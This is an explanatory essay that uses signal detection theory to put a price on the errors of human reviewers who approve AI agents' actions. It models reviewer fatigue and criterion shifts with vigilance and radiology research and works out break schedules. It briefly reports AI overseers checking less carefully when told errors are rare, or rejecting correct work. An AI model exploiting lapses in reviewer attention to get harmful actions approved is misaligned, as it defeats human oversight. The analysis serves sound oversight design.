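# Pricing the errors of tiring human reviewers of AI actions with signal detection theory

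## How a reviewer's errors become a cost per action

Human approval is a common safeguard on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting on other software, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. When the agent proposes an action, the system pauses until a person approves or rejects it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes this approval gate as the standard safety response across agent frameworks, usually with a software filter that sends only the risky actions to a person.

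People usually calculate the gate's cost by multiplying the reviewer's minutes by the reviewer's wage. This time price leaves out the losses when a reviewer approves a harmful action or rejects a sound one. The error price is the expected cost of those mistakes, averaged over all reviewed actions. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how people and instruments detect faint signals, gives a way to calculate it. The calculation uses how well the reviewer tells harmful actions from sound ones, how readily they reject actions, the share of actions that are harmful, and the loss from each kind of mistake.

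### The time price alone

OpenAI published a clear case of time-only pricing in 2025. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, estimated what an employer saves when an expert hands a task to a model, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result is not good enough. Their expected cost per task is:

cost = model cost + review cost + (1 − w) × cost of doing the task by hand

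Here w is the share of tasks on which expert graders preferred the model's work to a human expert's. The review cost counts only the reviewer's time, which averages 109 minutes, or $86 at median wages. Doing the task by hand costs $361. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons and cost less than a dollar a task, so the sum is about $307, a modest saving.

The formula assumes that the expert reviewer redoes every task on which the model's work fell short and accepts all the rest. Yet the human graders whose preferences supply w agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their analysis omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes. When other experts looked again at the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, they rated roughly 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper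 on how to measure the time that AI saves, objects that GDPval treats review as perfect and so leaves out the errors that escape it, even though any finite check misses something.

A formula closer to the approval gate also leaves the consequences of undetected errors out of the cost. *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026), a proposed cost model for software projects in which agents do much of the work, calculates the cost of review as the number of checkpoints times the hours per checkpoint times the reviewer's hourly cost. It then adds the cost of rework, which is the rejection rate times the hours of rework times the same hourly cost. At the strictest of the model's four oversight levels, a person approves every agent action. The consequences of an undetected error help determine which level a project should choose, but they aren't included in either term. A reviewer who speeds up and stops rejecting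 anything therefore lowers both terms and appears to be the cheapest available.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also includes harm, but only for actions that nobody reviews. A reviewed action carries only the cost of the review, which again amounts to assuming that the reviewer makes no errors.

Lijo ran a small experiment on how far the two prices can diverge, using an AI model as the reviewer instead of a person. The model checked short financial briefs against company filings, under instructions that counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. A wrong figure appeared in 30% of the drafts. When Lijo told the model the true rate, it caught every wrong figure. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups out of a possible nine, and 22.5% of briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. The hastier review saved 21 minutes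 of checking per draft but added an average of 135 minutes downstream, so counting only the checking time would have shown an improvement.

### Two curves and a cut-off

Signal detection theory applies when someone must answer a yes-or-no question from noisy evidence. Landy's introductory chapter, *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of looking down a street on a foggy night and deciding whether somebody is approaching. The sound of footsteps, a trace of cologne and a faint outline combine into a single strength of evidence, which varies from one occasion to the next even when the facts are the same. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as this kind of task, in which people search for cues of risk or bad behaviour. For an approval gate, the signal is a harmful action and "yes" means "reject".

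We can represent how suspicious each proposed action looks to the reviewer as a number. Sound actions mostly get low numbers and harmful ones get higher numbers, but a few sound actions look alarming, such as a bulk deletion the user asked for, and a few harmful ones look routine. A plot of how often each number occurs therefore shows two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for harmful actions further to the right.

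In the standard version of the theory, both curves have the same width. The distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the reviewer can only guess. At d′ = 2, about 16% of each curve still lies on the wrong side of the midpoint between the peaks.

Because the curves overlap, the reviewer needs a cut-off: reject whatever looks more suspicious than this, approve the rest. The position of the cut-off is the criterion, c, which counts standard deviations from the midpoint. At c = 0 the reviewer is neutral. A positive c means a reviewer who is reluctant to reject and wants a lot of evidence first. A negative c means one who is quick to reject. (Some texts, Landy's among them, measure the criterion from the peak of the left-hand curve instead. Subtracting d′/2 converts their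 figure to this one.)

Four outcomes are possible:

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | Hit | Miss |
| Sound action | False alarm | Correct approval |

The share of harmful actions that the reviewer rejects is the detection rate, H. The share of sound actions that the reviewer rejects is the false-alarm rate, F. Each is the area under one of the curves to the right of the cut-off:

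H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−1) is 16%. A neutral reviewer with d′ = 2 therefore catches 84% of harmful actions and wrongly rejects 16% of sound ones. Moving the cut-off raises or lowers both rates together, so at a given d′ the reviewer can catch more harmful actions only by rejecting more sound ones.

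We keep both d′ and the criterion because a single accuracy score cannot separate a reviewer who has become worse at telling correct work from faulty work from one who has become more suspicious. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found an example among AI overseers. They asked five language models to accept or reject an assistant's recommendations, some correct and some with a planted error. They varied how much the assistant said about its own checking, and whether each piece of evidence carried a label naming the option it described. Without the labels, the overseers' pooled accuracy fell from 80% to 70% when the assistant went from giving no account of its checking to giving a detailed one. Their d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66 over the same change. Accuracy fell because the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.59, and the overseers wrongly rejected 60% of correct work instead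 of 39%. A stronger model would not have fixed that, since the fault lay in the overseers' threshold for rejecting work.

Experiments show that people also move their cut-offs when the relative costs of a miss and a false alarm change. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, a chapter written for American intelligence agencies, gives a possible example from the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark tracked an Iraqi jet, did not judge it hostile, and lost 37 sailors to its missiles. Fourteen months later the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. McClelland conjectures from these two events that the first error, a miss, made commanders in the Gulf readier to fire, which made the second, a false alarm, more likely.

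To estimate d′ and c for an actual reviewer, one runs the formulas backwards. Write z for the inverse of Φ. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

In Landy's example, an observer caught 47 of 60 signals and wrongly flagged 21 of 60 trials without a signal. That gives H = 78%, F = 35%, d′ = 1.17 and, measured from the midpoint, c = −0.20. If the observer catches every signal or never raises a false alarm, z becomes infinite, and the usual correction is to add half a trial to each of the four counts. The correction matters for approval gates because the counts of harmful actions will be small. If 1% of actions are harmful, a reviewer has to check about 6,000 actions to see 60 harmful ones.

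### From errors to dollars

Turning these rates into money takes three more quantities. The base rate, p, is the share of reviewed actions that are harmful. L_M is the loss from a miss, and L_F is the loss from a false alarm, such as the delay and rework that follow when a reviewer blocks something sound. Then:

cost per action = wage × time + p × (1 − H) × L_M + (1 − p) × F × L_F

The first term is the time price, and the other two make up the error price. A miss occurs when an action is harmful (probability p) and the reviewer approves it (probability 1 − H). A false alarm occurs when an action is sound and the reviewer rejects it. Correct decisions are assumed to cost only the time they take. If a harmful action still costs something to clean up after it is caught, L_M should be the cost of missing it minus the cost of catching it, with the clean-up cost added as a separate charge.

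Take an invented example. An agent sends its actions to one reviewer, who spends 30 seconds on each and earns $60 an hour, so the time price is $0.50. One action in a hundred is harmful. A miss costs $2,000 and a false alarm costs $5. The reviewer's d′ is 2. The cost of an action then depends on where the reviewer puts the cut-off:

| | H | F | Time | Misses | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
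| Quick to reject (c = −0.70) | 96% | 38% | $0.50 | $0.89 | $1.89 | $3.28 |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 84% | 16% | $0.50 | $3.17 | $0.79 | $4.46 |
| Reluctant to reject (c = 1) | 50% | 2% | $0.50 | $10.00 | $0.11 | $10.61 |
| No review | 0% | 0% | $0 | $20.00 | $0 | $20.00 |

The time column is the same for all three reviewers, so a manager who looked only at time would not see that one costs more than three times as much as another. Over eight hours without a break, each reviewer would handle 960 actions and earn $480. In that time, a neutral reviewer's errors would cost about $3,800 and a reluctant reviewer's about $9,700.

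The table leaves out a switch that rejects every action unseen. It would cost $4.95 per action, less than half of what the reluctant reviewer costs. In practice, though, an agent whose every action is rejected is useless, so the $5 figure would no longer hold. Deciding when review is worth having at all requires a separate calculation, which depends on how well anyone knows these losses.

This sum depends heavily on the base rate of flawed work. Chen and colleagues calculate the cost of their overseers' shift toward rejection in the same way, as a weighted sum of misses and false alarms. In a batch split evenly between correct and flawed work, the shift lowers the total cost once a miss costs about 15 times as much as a false alarm. If the error rates stay the same but only 1% of the work is flawed, the required ratio rises to about 1,500, because there are 99 opportunities for a false alarm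 for every opportunity to miss.

### The cheapest cut-off

The table suggests that some cut-off is cheapest, and the formula gives it exactly. Imagine that the reviewer raises the cut-off by a sliver. A few harmful actions that used to fail now pass, which adds to the cost. A few sound actions that used to fail now pass as well, which reduces it. How many of each depends on the heights of the two curves at the cut-off. At the cheapest point the two effects cancel:

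p × L_M × (height of the harmful curve) = (1 − p) × L_F × (height of the sound curve)

Divide through, and the ratio of the harmful curve's height to the sound curve's height must equal (1 − p) × L_F / (p × L_M). Call this value β*. The height of a bell curve at a distance x from its peak is proportional to exp(−x²/2). The cut-off lies c − d′/2 from the peak of the harmful curve and c + d′/2 from the peak of the sound one. Put those distances in, and the squared terms cancel until the ratio of heights is simply exp(c × d′). So:

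ln β* = ln[(1 − p) × L_F / (p × L_M)]

c* = ln β* / d′

Since exp(c × d′) increases with c, the cost falls until the cut-off reaches c* and rises after it, so c* minimises the cost. Landy derives the same rule from a table of payoffs, and *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* states it in this form, with zero as the neutral point.

In the example, β* is $4.95 divided by $20, or 0.2475. Its logarithm is −1.40, and half of that is −0.70, which appears in the top row of the table.

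The reviewer should reject an action whenever the expected loss from approving it exceeds the expected loss from rejecting it. With losses of $2,000 and $5, that means rejecting any action whose chance of harm is above 1 in 401. The average action in this queue has a 1 in 100 chance of being harmful before review, so the reviewer should reject an action by default and approve it only after finding reasons to.

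Under that policy, out of 10,000 actions, the best-placed reviewer catches about 96 of the 100 harmful ones and rejects nearly 3,800 sound ones, or about 40 false alarms for every hit. A high ratio of false alarms to hits is hard to avoid when targets are rare. McClelland gives the example of a drug test that catches 95% of users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 20 of 1,000 employees use drugs, the test flags 19 users and 49 innocent people.

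Rejecting 38% of sound actions is the cheapest policy if a false alarm costs $5, but many teams would refuse to run an agent on those terms. Those teams are disputing the inputs to the calculation. A neutral cut-off is cheapest only when a false alarm costs about $20, so a reviewer who uses one is acting as though it does, whether or not anyone has chosen that figure.

The rarity of harm and the size of the losses push c* in opposite directions. Landy describes the same bind for airport baggage screeners: bombs are so rare that a screener should want strong evidence of one, but missing one is so terrible that a screener should want very little. The two effects add on a logarithmic scale. In the example, odds of 99 to 1 against harm push the reviewer toward approval by 4.60, and a loss ratio of 400 to 1 pushes toward rejection by 5.99, which leaves the −1.40 above. A real reviewer may not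 reach c*, because Landy reports that when experimenters make the odds or payoffs lopsided, people typically move their cut-offs the right way but not far enough. In the example, going only halfway to c*, to −0.35, raises the cost just from $3.28 to $3.55. Drifting past neutral toward approval is more expensive.

The best cut-off also depends on sensitivity, because d′ is in the denominator. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" signal detection theory*, a tutorial that adds economic utility to the theory, point out that the less sensitive the observer, the larger the best bias. With d′ = 3, the best cut-off in the example is −0.47 and an action costs $1.74. With d′ = 1, it is −1.40 and an action costs $5.11. Rejecting every action unseen would cost $4.95 per action, so even with a perfectly placed cut-off, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 would not save enough to cover the cost of the 30 seconds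 spent on review.

### What sensitivity to expect

So the example turns on whether d′ = 2 is a reasonable guess. Some reference values come from Scurich, John and Burns, in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, a report funded by the US Department of Homeland Security on how to choose airline passengers for quicker screening. They reproduce estimates of d′ for familiar tests and forecasts from a 2002 review by Arkes and Mellers:

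| Judgment | d′ |
|---|---|
| Polygraph examination | 1.5–2.3 (one estimate: 2.7) |
| Eyewitness identification of a face | 0.8 |
| Cervical cancer test, experts | 1.6 |
| Cervical cancer test, algorithm | 1.8 |
| PSA test for prostate cancer | 2.0 |
| Forecast of rain in Chicago | 1.5 |
| Forecast of minimum temperature in Albuquerque | 1.7 |
| Forecast of tornadoes | 1.0 |
| Forecast of fog at Canberra airport | 0.8–1.2 |
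| Prediction of job success in the US Navy | 0.6–0.8 |

Common diagnostic tests mostly fall between 1 and 2, and researchers rarely report 3 or more. A d′ of 2 is therefore a fairly generous assumption for someone who gives each action 30 seconds. None of these tasks involves reviewing an agent's actions, and Scurich and colleagues had no data from which to estimate d′ even for the passenger risk scores they were writing about. The list is useful mainly for spotting overly optimistic assumptions, such as a reviewer with a d′ of 4, which is well above every entry in it.

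Scurich and colleagues also calculate the error rates possible at each d′. With a neutral cut-off, the two error rates are equal, at about 30% when d′ is 1 and about 15% when d′ is 2. Reducing both to 5% requires a d′ above 3, and reducing both to 1% requires a d′ above 4.5.

An organisation might instead set a limit on the error it fears most and accept whatever rate of the other error results. The aviation report does this for passengers, and because the two curves have the same shape, its results carry over to harmful and sound actions. At ordinary levels of sensitivity, reviewers who must miss almost no harmful actions have to reject most of what they see. A reviewer with d′ = 2 who must miss no more than 10% of harmful actions will reject about 23% of sound ones, and lowering the limit to 1% raises that to 62%. With d′ = 1, the reviewer will reject 60% of sound actions at the 10% limit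 and 90% at the 1% limit.

According to the report, the cost of misplacing the cut-off rises more steeply when d′ is high, so the reviewers who discriminate best are the ones whose cut-off most needs attention. A cut-off that varies also raises the expected cost of errors, even if it is right on average. The US Transportation Security Administration selects passengers for quick screening partly at random, so that an attacker cannot learn the rule and exploit it. Scurich and colleagues calculate that at d′ = 2 a moderate degree of randomness nearly doubles the expected cost of errors, from 0.16 to 0.30 on a scale where each error costs 1. Randomness at the airport provides some deterrence, but a reviewer who is strict about one action and lax about the next, for no reason in the actions themselves, incurs the same sort of loss without any benefit.

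### When the reviewer changes during the shift

All of these calculations assume that the reviewer's d′ and c stay constant throughout a shift. Suppose instead that the neutral reviewer in the example catches 84% of harmful actions at the start of the day and 69% at the end. If d′ has fallen from 2 to 1 and the criterion has not moved, the false-alarm rate has risen from 16% to 31%, and an action now costs $8.20. If d′ has held at 2 and the criterion has risen from 0 to 0.5, the false-alarm rate has fallen to 7%, and an action costs $7.00. The two cases call for different remedies even though the detection rate is the same. A break might restore the reviewer's discrimination in the first case, while the second may need only a reminder of what a miss costs.

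Researchers who study sustained attention often face this ambiguity. The vigilance decrement is their term for the fall in detection rate as a person keeps watching for rare targets, and *Beyond detection rate* presents signal detection theory as a way to understand it. Over a working day, d′ may drop, c may rise or fall, and F will change with both. There are four views on what causes these changes. The first three attribute them to hours on the task, the rarity of harmful actions, and the length of the queue, respectively. The fourth is that experienced people doing their real work barely change at all.

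## The view that discrimination fades with time on task, so shift length sets the price

According to the first view, people get worse at telling targets from everything else the longer they look. A reviewer's d′ falls during the shift while the criterion stays the same. If so, the decision that most affects the error price is how long a reviewer works before stopping.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips that marked German submarines. They missed more blips as a flight went on, even though they had every reason to stay alert. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, research on the problem began with his attempt to find the best shift length for a radar operator.

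*Vigilance*, See's 2014 review for Sandia National Laboratories, describes Mackworth's test. A black pointer moved 0.3 inches around a blank dial once a second. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches instead, and the observer had to press a key. Over the two-hour session, detections dropped sharply between the first half hour and the second, then declined more slowly. A National Academies chapter, *Vigilance and Target Detection*, puts the early drop at about 10%. In later experiments of this kind, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

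Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research by Klein and Feltmate (2025), reports that a half-hour break could reduce or eliminate it. A telephone call in the middle of the session also helped, as did telling people how well they were doing, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. The results for breaks and urging suggest fatigue more than laziness, though neither the call nor the feedback offers much rest.

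### Which tasks wear down discrimination

By the 1970s, experimenters had traced some falls in detection to a lower d′ and others to a higher criterion. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman concluded in 1979 that d′ falls only when a task both loads memory and presents events quickly.

A task loads memory when people must compare each item with a remembered standard, such as the normal loudness of a tone. Researchers call this a successive task. In a simultaneous task, the observer has everything needed for the judgment at hand, such as two lights, one dimmer than the other. Events arrive "quickly" when they are roughly 2.5 seconds apart or less.

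Klein and Feltmate describe the experiment behind the claim, in which Parasuraman played people a sound 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Some listened for a faint tone inside a burst of noise, which is a simultaneous task. Others heard a tone every time and listened for one that was slightly louder, which requires remembering the usual loudness. They rated their confidence after every sound, so Parasuraman could estimate d′ separately from the criterion. d′ fell in only one of the four conditions, the louder-tone task at 30 sounds a minute. In a second experiment, with lights, d′ again fell only when people had to remember a standard.

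According to See, the most widely supported explanation is resource theory, which treats attention as a limited supply that a demanding task uses up faster than the mind can replenish it. Attention runs down faster when the task requires holding a standard in memory or judging a rapid stream of events.

An approval gate has the first feature, because the reviewer compares each action with things held in memory, such as what the user asked for and what the organisation forbids. But the reviewer in the running example sees one action every 30 seconds, which is 12 times slower than Parasuraman's threshold, so under his taxonomy d′ should not fall. The effective event rate may be higher, though. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) suggests that radiologists may experience a high event rate because each image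 contains several regions to classify. A long command or an edit to several files might have the same effect on a reviewer.

The better reason to expect a decline at slow speeds comes from a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues. They collected 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 experimental conditions, and calculated how much sensitivity fell between the first and last periods of each session. The average effect was 0.71. They also separated sensory tasks, such as judging brightness, from tasks with symbols, such as letters and digits. Klein and Feltmate reproduce the averages, shown here with the number of conditions in brackets:

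| Type of task | Sensory, slow | Sensory, fast | Symbolic, slow | Symbolic, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Successive | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

Reading commands and comparing them with a remembered rule is closest to the slow, symbolic, successive group. That group's average effect is 0.78, about the same as at high speed, so slowing the queue would give little protection. But that figure comes from only three conditions, and the symbols were much simpler than an agent's commands. In one study, people looked for the digit zero in a series of blurred digits.

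See and colleagues calculated these effect sizes by dividing each fall by the scatter of the scores in that experiment. The same effect size could therefore represent a large or a small change in d′, so we can't subtract 0.71 from a reviewer's d′. The running example instead uses a rough figure from an earlier review by John Swets, who put the fall at about 20% in the studies that found a significant one. That takes a reviewer's d′ from 2.0 to 1.6.

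Recent experiments still disagree about whether d′ falls with time on task. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of 800-millisecond images and looked for ones that lasted 1,200 milliseconds. The task is fast and depends on a remembered duration. d′ fell, but the criterion also rose. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) concluded that, as their title puts it, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. Some apparent losses of d′ may also be measurement artefacts, which can appear when false alarms are close to zero.

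### Radiologists at the end of a shift

A radiologist's job is closer to an approval reviewer's. Radiologists examine one case after another for hours, and hospitals often have a second reader who can find their mistakes.

*Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents* (Ruutiainen et al., 2013) examines the work of trainee radiologists on 12-hour night shifts at one hospital. Senior radiologists checked 8,062 of the trainees' reports and found 79 major discrepancies, meaning changes of interpretation that could affect a patient's care. The rate was 2% in the last two hours of the shift and 1% in the first ten. After adjustment for the type of scan, the number of examinations in the shift and several other factors, the odds of a major discrepancy were 1.94 times as high in the last two hours (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.21). The number of examinations made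 no detectable difference.

Only 23 of the discrepancies fell in those last two hours, which is why the interval is so wide. Those hours ran from about 5 a.m. to 7 a.m., when the body clock makes most people sleepy however long they have worked. Ruutiainen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of time of day from that of time worked. A study at the North American air defence command raises the same doubt. According to See, the experimenters added simulated aircraft to the live radar picture so that they knew what the operators should find. Detection didn't generally decline over a shift, but it did on the shift that began at midnight.

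The hospital then shortened the night shift to ten hours. Itri, Ruutiainen and Scanlon (2011), in *Reducing the Impact of Fatigue on Resident Major Discrepancy Rate*, compared the six months before the change with the six months after and found that the overall rate of major discrepancies fell from 1.0% to 0.5%. This is the most direct evidence that shift length matters, because the hospital changed the shift length itself. But on the earlier figures, removing the worst two hours should have lowered the average only to about 0.8%. Either the shorter nights helped throughout the shift, perhaps because the residents slept more, or something else changed that July.

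Results from other hospitals are mixed. Patient Safety Solutions' *The Off Hours Effect in Radiology* (2020) describes a study of CT scans in which the error rate rose from 2.5% in the first half of night assignments to 3.7% in the second. But *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025) found no rise in errors late in the night at a hospital that gives its radiologists 24 hours of rest before a night shift. The paper attributes this result to the rest, which fits this view, but the radiologists also had fewer reports to write per hour at night.

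The largest study, *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018), examined the 2015 records of a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. The 2,922,377 examinations included 4,294 major discrepancies, or 0.15%. Shifts with a discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. They were also longer, averaging 8.97 hours compared with 7.98 for shifts without one, according to Health Imaging.

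These averages are weaker evidence than they seem. A shift with 200 examinations has about twice as many chances to contain an error as a shift with 100, so shifts with errors will have more examinations than average even if the risk per examination is constant. The expected excess is the variance of shift volume divided by its mean. With a standard deviation of 60.24 and a mean of 67.60, that is about 54 examinations. Constant risk would thus give an average of about 121 examinations in shifts with an error, and the observed average was 119. The same calculation for shift length, assuming a steady pace of reading, gives 8.85 hours, close to the 8.97 observed.

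The timing of errors within shifts is more persuasive evidence. Hanna and colleagues found that discrepancies peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. Many shifts had ended by then, so the peak is hard to explain unless each examination had become more likely to produce a discrepancy or the radiologists were reading much faster.

All of these studies count misses and false alarms together, so they can't show whether d′ fell. Laboratory tests can. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, review several that measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal image more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. This measure doesn't depend on where the reader puts the cut-off. If the two bell curves have equal width, it converts directly into sensitivity:

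d′ = √2 × z(area)

In one test, 40 radiologists and residents looked for bone fractures before and after a day's work. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.885 to 0.852, so d′ fell from 1.70 to 1.48. In another, 12 radiologists read bone X-rays once during the day and once after a night shift. Their accuracy fell from 0.926 to 0.806, which corresponds to losing about 40% of d′, twice the loss in the running example.

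Those tests are the best support for this view from radiology, but other studies support it less. A day's work made residents worse at finding nodules in lung scans but did not affect senior radiologists. Eight hours of work did not affect detection of major fractures on CT scans, and a very large breast screening trial found no decline within a batch of mammograms.

### Finding the cheapest session length

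If d′ falls with time on task and rest restores it, a manager can choose how long reviewers work between breaks. Shorter sessions mean fewer errors but more paid time spent not reviewing. Factory managers faced a similar choice with their inspectors, and Klein and Feltmate quote a researcher who valued signal detection theory partly because it gave an economic case for improving inspectors' work.

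Let T be the minutes of work between breaks, n the number of actions reviewed per minute, and B the cost of a break. Then:

cost per action = wage × time + average error price over the session + B / (n × T)

To get the average error price, we first need d′ at each minute of the session. For the neutral reviewer in the running example, both error rates equal Φ(−d′/2), so the error price is ($20.00 + $4.95) × Φ(−d′/2). A fall in d′ from 2.0 to 1.6 raises that price from $3.96 to $5.29 and the total cost of an action from $4.46 to about $5.79.

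How quickly the reviewer gets there matters as much as how far d′ falls. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that most studies find a steep early decline followed by a plateau. A simple version has d′ falling in a straight line from 2.0 to 1.6 over the first 30 minutes, then staying there. A slower alternative, closer to ordinary tiredness, spreads the same fall evenly over eight hours. Suppose that a break lasts 10 minutes, costs $10 in wages and restores the reviewer completely:

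| Work between breaks | Cost per action, 30-minute fall | Cost per action, 8-hour fall |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $5.10 | $4.81 |
| 30 minutes | $5.27 | $4.66 |
| 1 hour | $5.53 | $4.62 |
| 2 hours | $5.66 | $4.65 |
| 8 hours, no break | $5.74 | $5.10 |

With the fast decline, the cheapest session lasts about 15 minutes. With the slow one, it lasts about an hour.

A short formula gives nearly the same answers. If the error price rises by k dollars for each minute worked, a session of T minutes adds an average of kT/2 to the cost of an action, while the break adds B/(nT). Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, so:

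T* = √(2B / nk)

For the fast decline, k is $1.33 divided by 30 minutes, or about 4.4 cents, and T* is 15 minutes. For the slow decline, k is one-sixteenth as large, so the best session is four times as long. Because of the square root, a moderate error in k or B has little effect on the best session length. For example, doubling the cost of a break lengthens the best session by only about 40%.

The formula no longer applies once d′ reaches its plateau, because further work doesn't lower d′ any more. In the fast case, a fully rested reviewer saves about $41 in errors over the first half hour compared with one already at the plateau, so a break is worth taking only if it costs less than $41. If recovery takes half an hour, as in Mackworth's experiment, the break costs $30 and is barely worth taking. The best schedule then costs $5.59 per action, compared with $5.74 for working without breaks.

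A 10-minute break probably won't undo several hours of fatigue, so the figures for the slow decline are optimistic. If only sleep restores the reviewer, the manager has to decide when to end the shift, and B becomes the cost of handing over to a fresh reviewer. Errors among Ruutiainen's residents followed a different pattern, changing little for ten hours and then rising suddenly. A reviewer with that pattern should stop before the rise, and Health Imaging's *Sleepy docs make for sloppy reports* says the researchers recommended a ten-hour limit for consecutive night shifts.

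The same loss of d′ can justify sessions of 15 minutes, an hour or ten hours, depending on when it happens. Nobody can yet predict how d′ will change over time on a new task. *Developing a Predictive Model for Vigilance Performance* describes the inability to predict how well people will sustain attention as a critical gap in the research. So an organisation would have to measure its own reviewers at several points in the shift.

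### What should happen to false alarms

In the running example, with the criterion fixed, the fall in d′ lowers the detection rate from 84% to 79% and raises the false-alarm rate from 16% to 21%. Cost rises by $1.33, of which $1.06 comes from misses and $0.26 from false alarms (the amounts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

A manager could check this prediction from the approval log without knowing which actions were harmful. Because 99% of the actions are sound, the overall rejection rate would rise from about 17% to 22%.

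The experimental evidence is mostly against this view. In Parasuraman's study of sounds, false alarms fell over time in all four conditions. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reanalysed six sets of radiology tests and found that false alarms also fell in the three longest sessions. During the session of 60 bone X-rays, the false-alarm rate fell by 27 percentage points while the detection rate barely changed. During the 100 chest X-rays, detection fell by 8 points and false alarms by 5, though the fall in false alarms was not statistically significant. During the 100 chest CT scans, detection fell by 41 points, and false alarms also fell.

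A drop in false alarms rules out the simplest form of this view, in which d′ changes while the criterion stays fixed, but it doesn't prove that discrimination has held up. In Parasuraman's fast, louder-tone condition, people raised fewer false alarms even though d′ fell, because they had also become more reluctant to respond.

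## The view that rarity makes reviewers reluctant to reject, so the base rate sets the price

According to the second view, people miss more targets over time mainly because they grow more reluctant to report them, as Parasuraman's listeners did. Someone who rarely sees a target comes to expect none and wants more evidence before reporting one. A reviewer's criterion c therefore rises while sensitivity d′ stays about the same, and the error price depends more on how rare harmful actions are than on how long the shift lasts.

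### A stricter criterion in study after study

The psychologists Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory first argued for this view in 1963, in one of the earliest studies to apply signal detection theory to vigilance. They concluded that observers grew more cautious during a session without becoming worse at discriminating. Klein and Feltmate note that detections did not fall in that study, so there was no decrement to explain. In 1965 Broadbent and Gregory showed people a flash of light every 3.5 seconds and asked whether it was brighter than usual, and whether they were sure. They again found no fall in d′.

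Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor had meanwhile found the opposite. Their observers watched for brief pauses in the movement of a clock hand, and d′ fell steadily. John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed this conflicting evidence twice, and by 1977 he had added about 30 newer studies, roughly half from industry. He found that the criterion consistently became stricter over time, which accounted for all of the drop in detections in many studies and part of it in almost all. Significant falls in d′ were uncommon.

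Swets's finding about the criterion has held up better than his finding about d′. See's 1995 meta-analysis found some loss of sensitivity in most of the conditions it covered, although David Thomson and colleagues have since questioned whether such losses are real. In the running example, even a small rise in the criterion c, from 0 to 0.3, adds about as much to the cost of errors as the 20% loss of d′ that Swets reported.

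### Matching rejections to expected targets

One proposed cause is probability matching, in which people try to report targets about as often as they believe targets occur. Practice trials often contain plenty of targets, so people may begin a session expecting too many. When few appear during the session, they report fewer, and both hits and false alarms fall.

A 1969 experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun, described by Klein and Feltmate, fits this account. Every two seconds people saw a row of six discs and looked for one slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a target ranged from 2% to 36%. People had more hits and more false alarms when targets were common. Their criterion rose during the session, and rose more when targets were rare, but d′ did not change.

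Matching the rejection rate to the base rate would be expensive at an approval gate. The neutral reviewer in the running example rejects about 17% of actions, although only 1% are harmful. Lowering rejections to 1% would require raising c to 1.46. The reviewer would then catch 32% of harmful actions and wrongly reject 0.7% of sound ones, and the cost per action would rise from $4.46 to $14.11. A reviewer who matches perfectly has exactly as many misses as false alarms, even though a miss costs $2,000 and a false alarm costs $5.

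If matching were the whole explanation, the decline would stop once people had learned the true rate. Experienced reviewers would start each shift reluctant to reject, and their detection rate would stay low all day. A manager who checked only for a decline during the shift would miss the problem. But matching does not easily explain why a half-hour break helped Mackworth's observers, since people don't learn how common targets are by resting.

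### Rare targets in longer searches

Vigilance experiments mostly use brief signals that people can miss by looking away. An approval reviewer can study an action for as long as they like, which is closer to reading an X-ray. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance tasks from screening, where the image stays up until the reader moves on.

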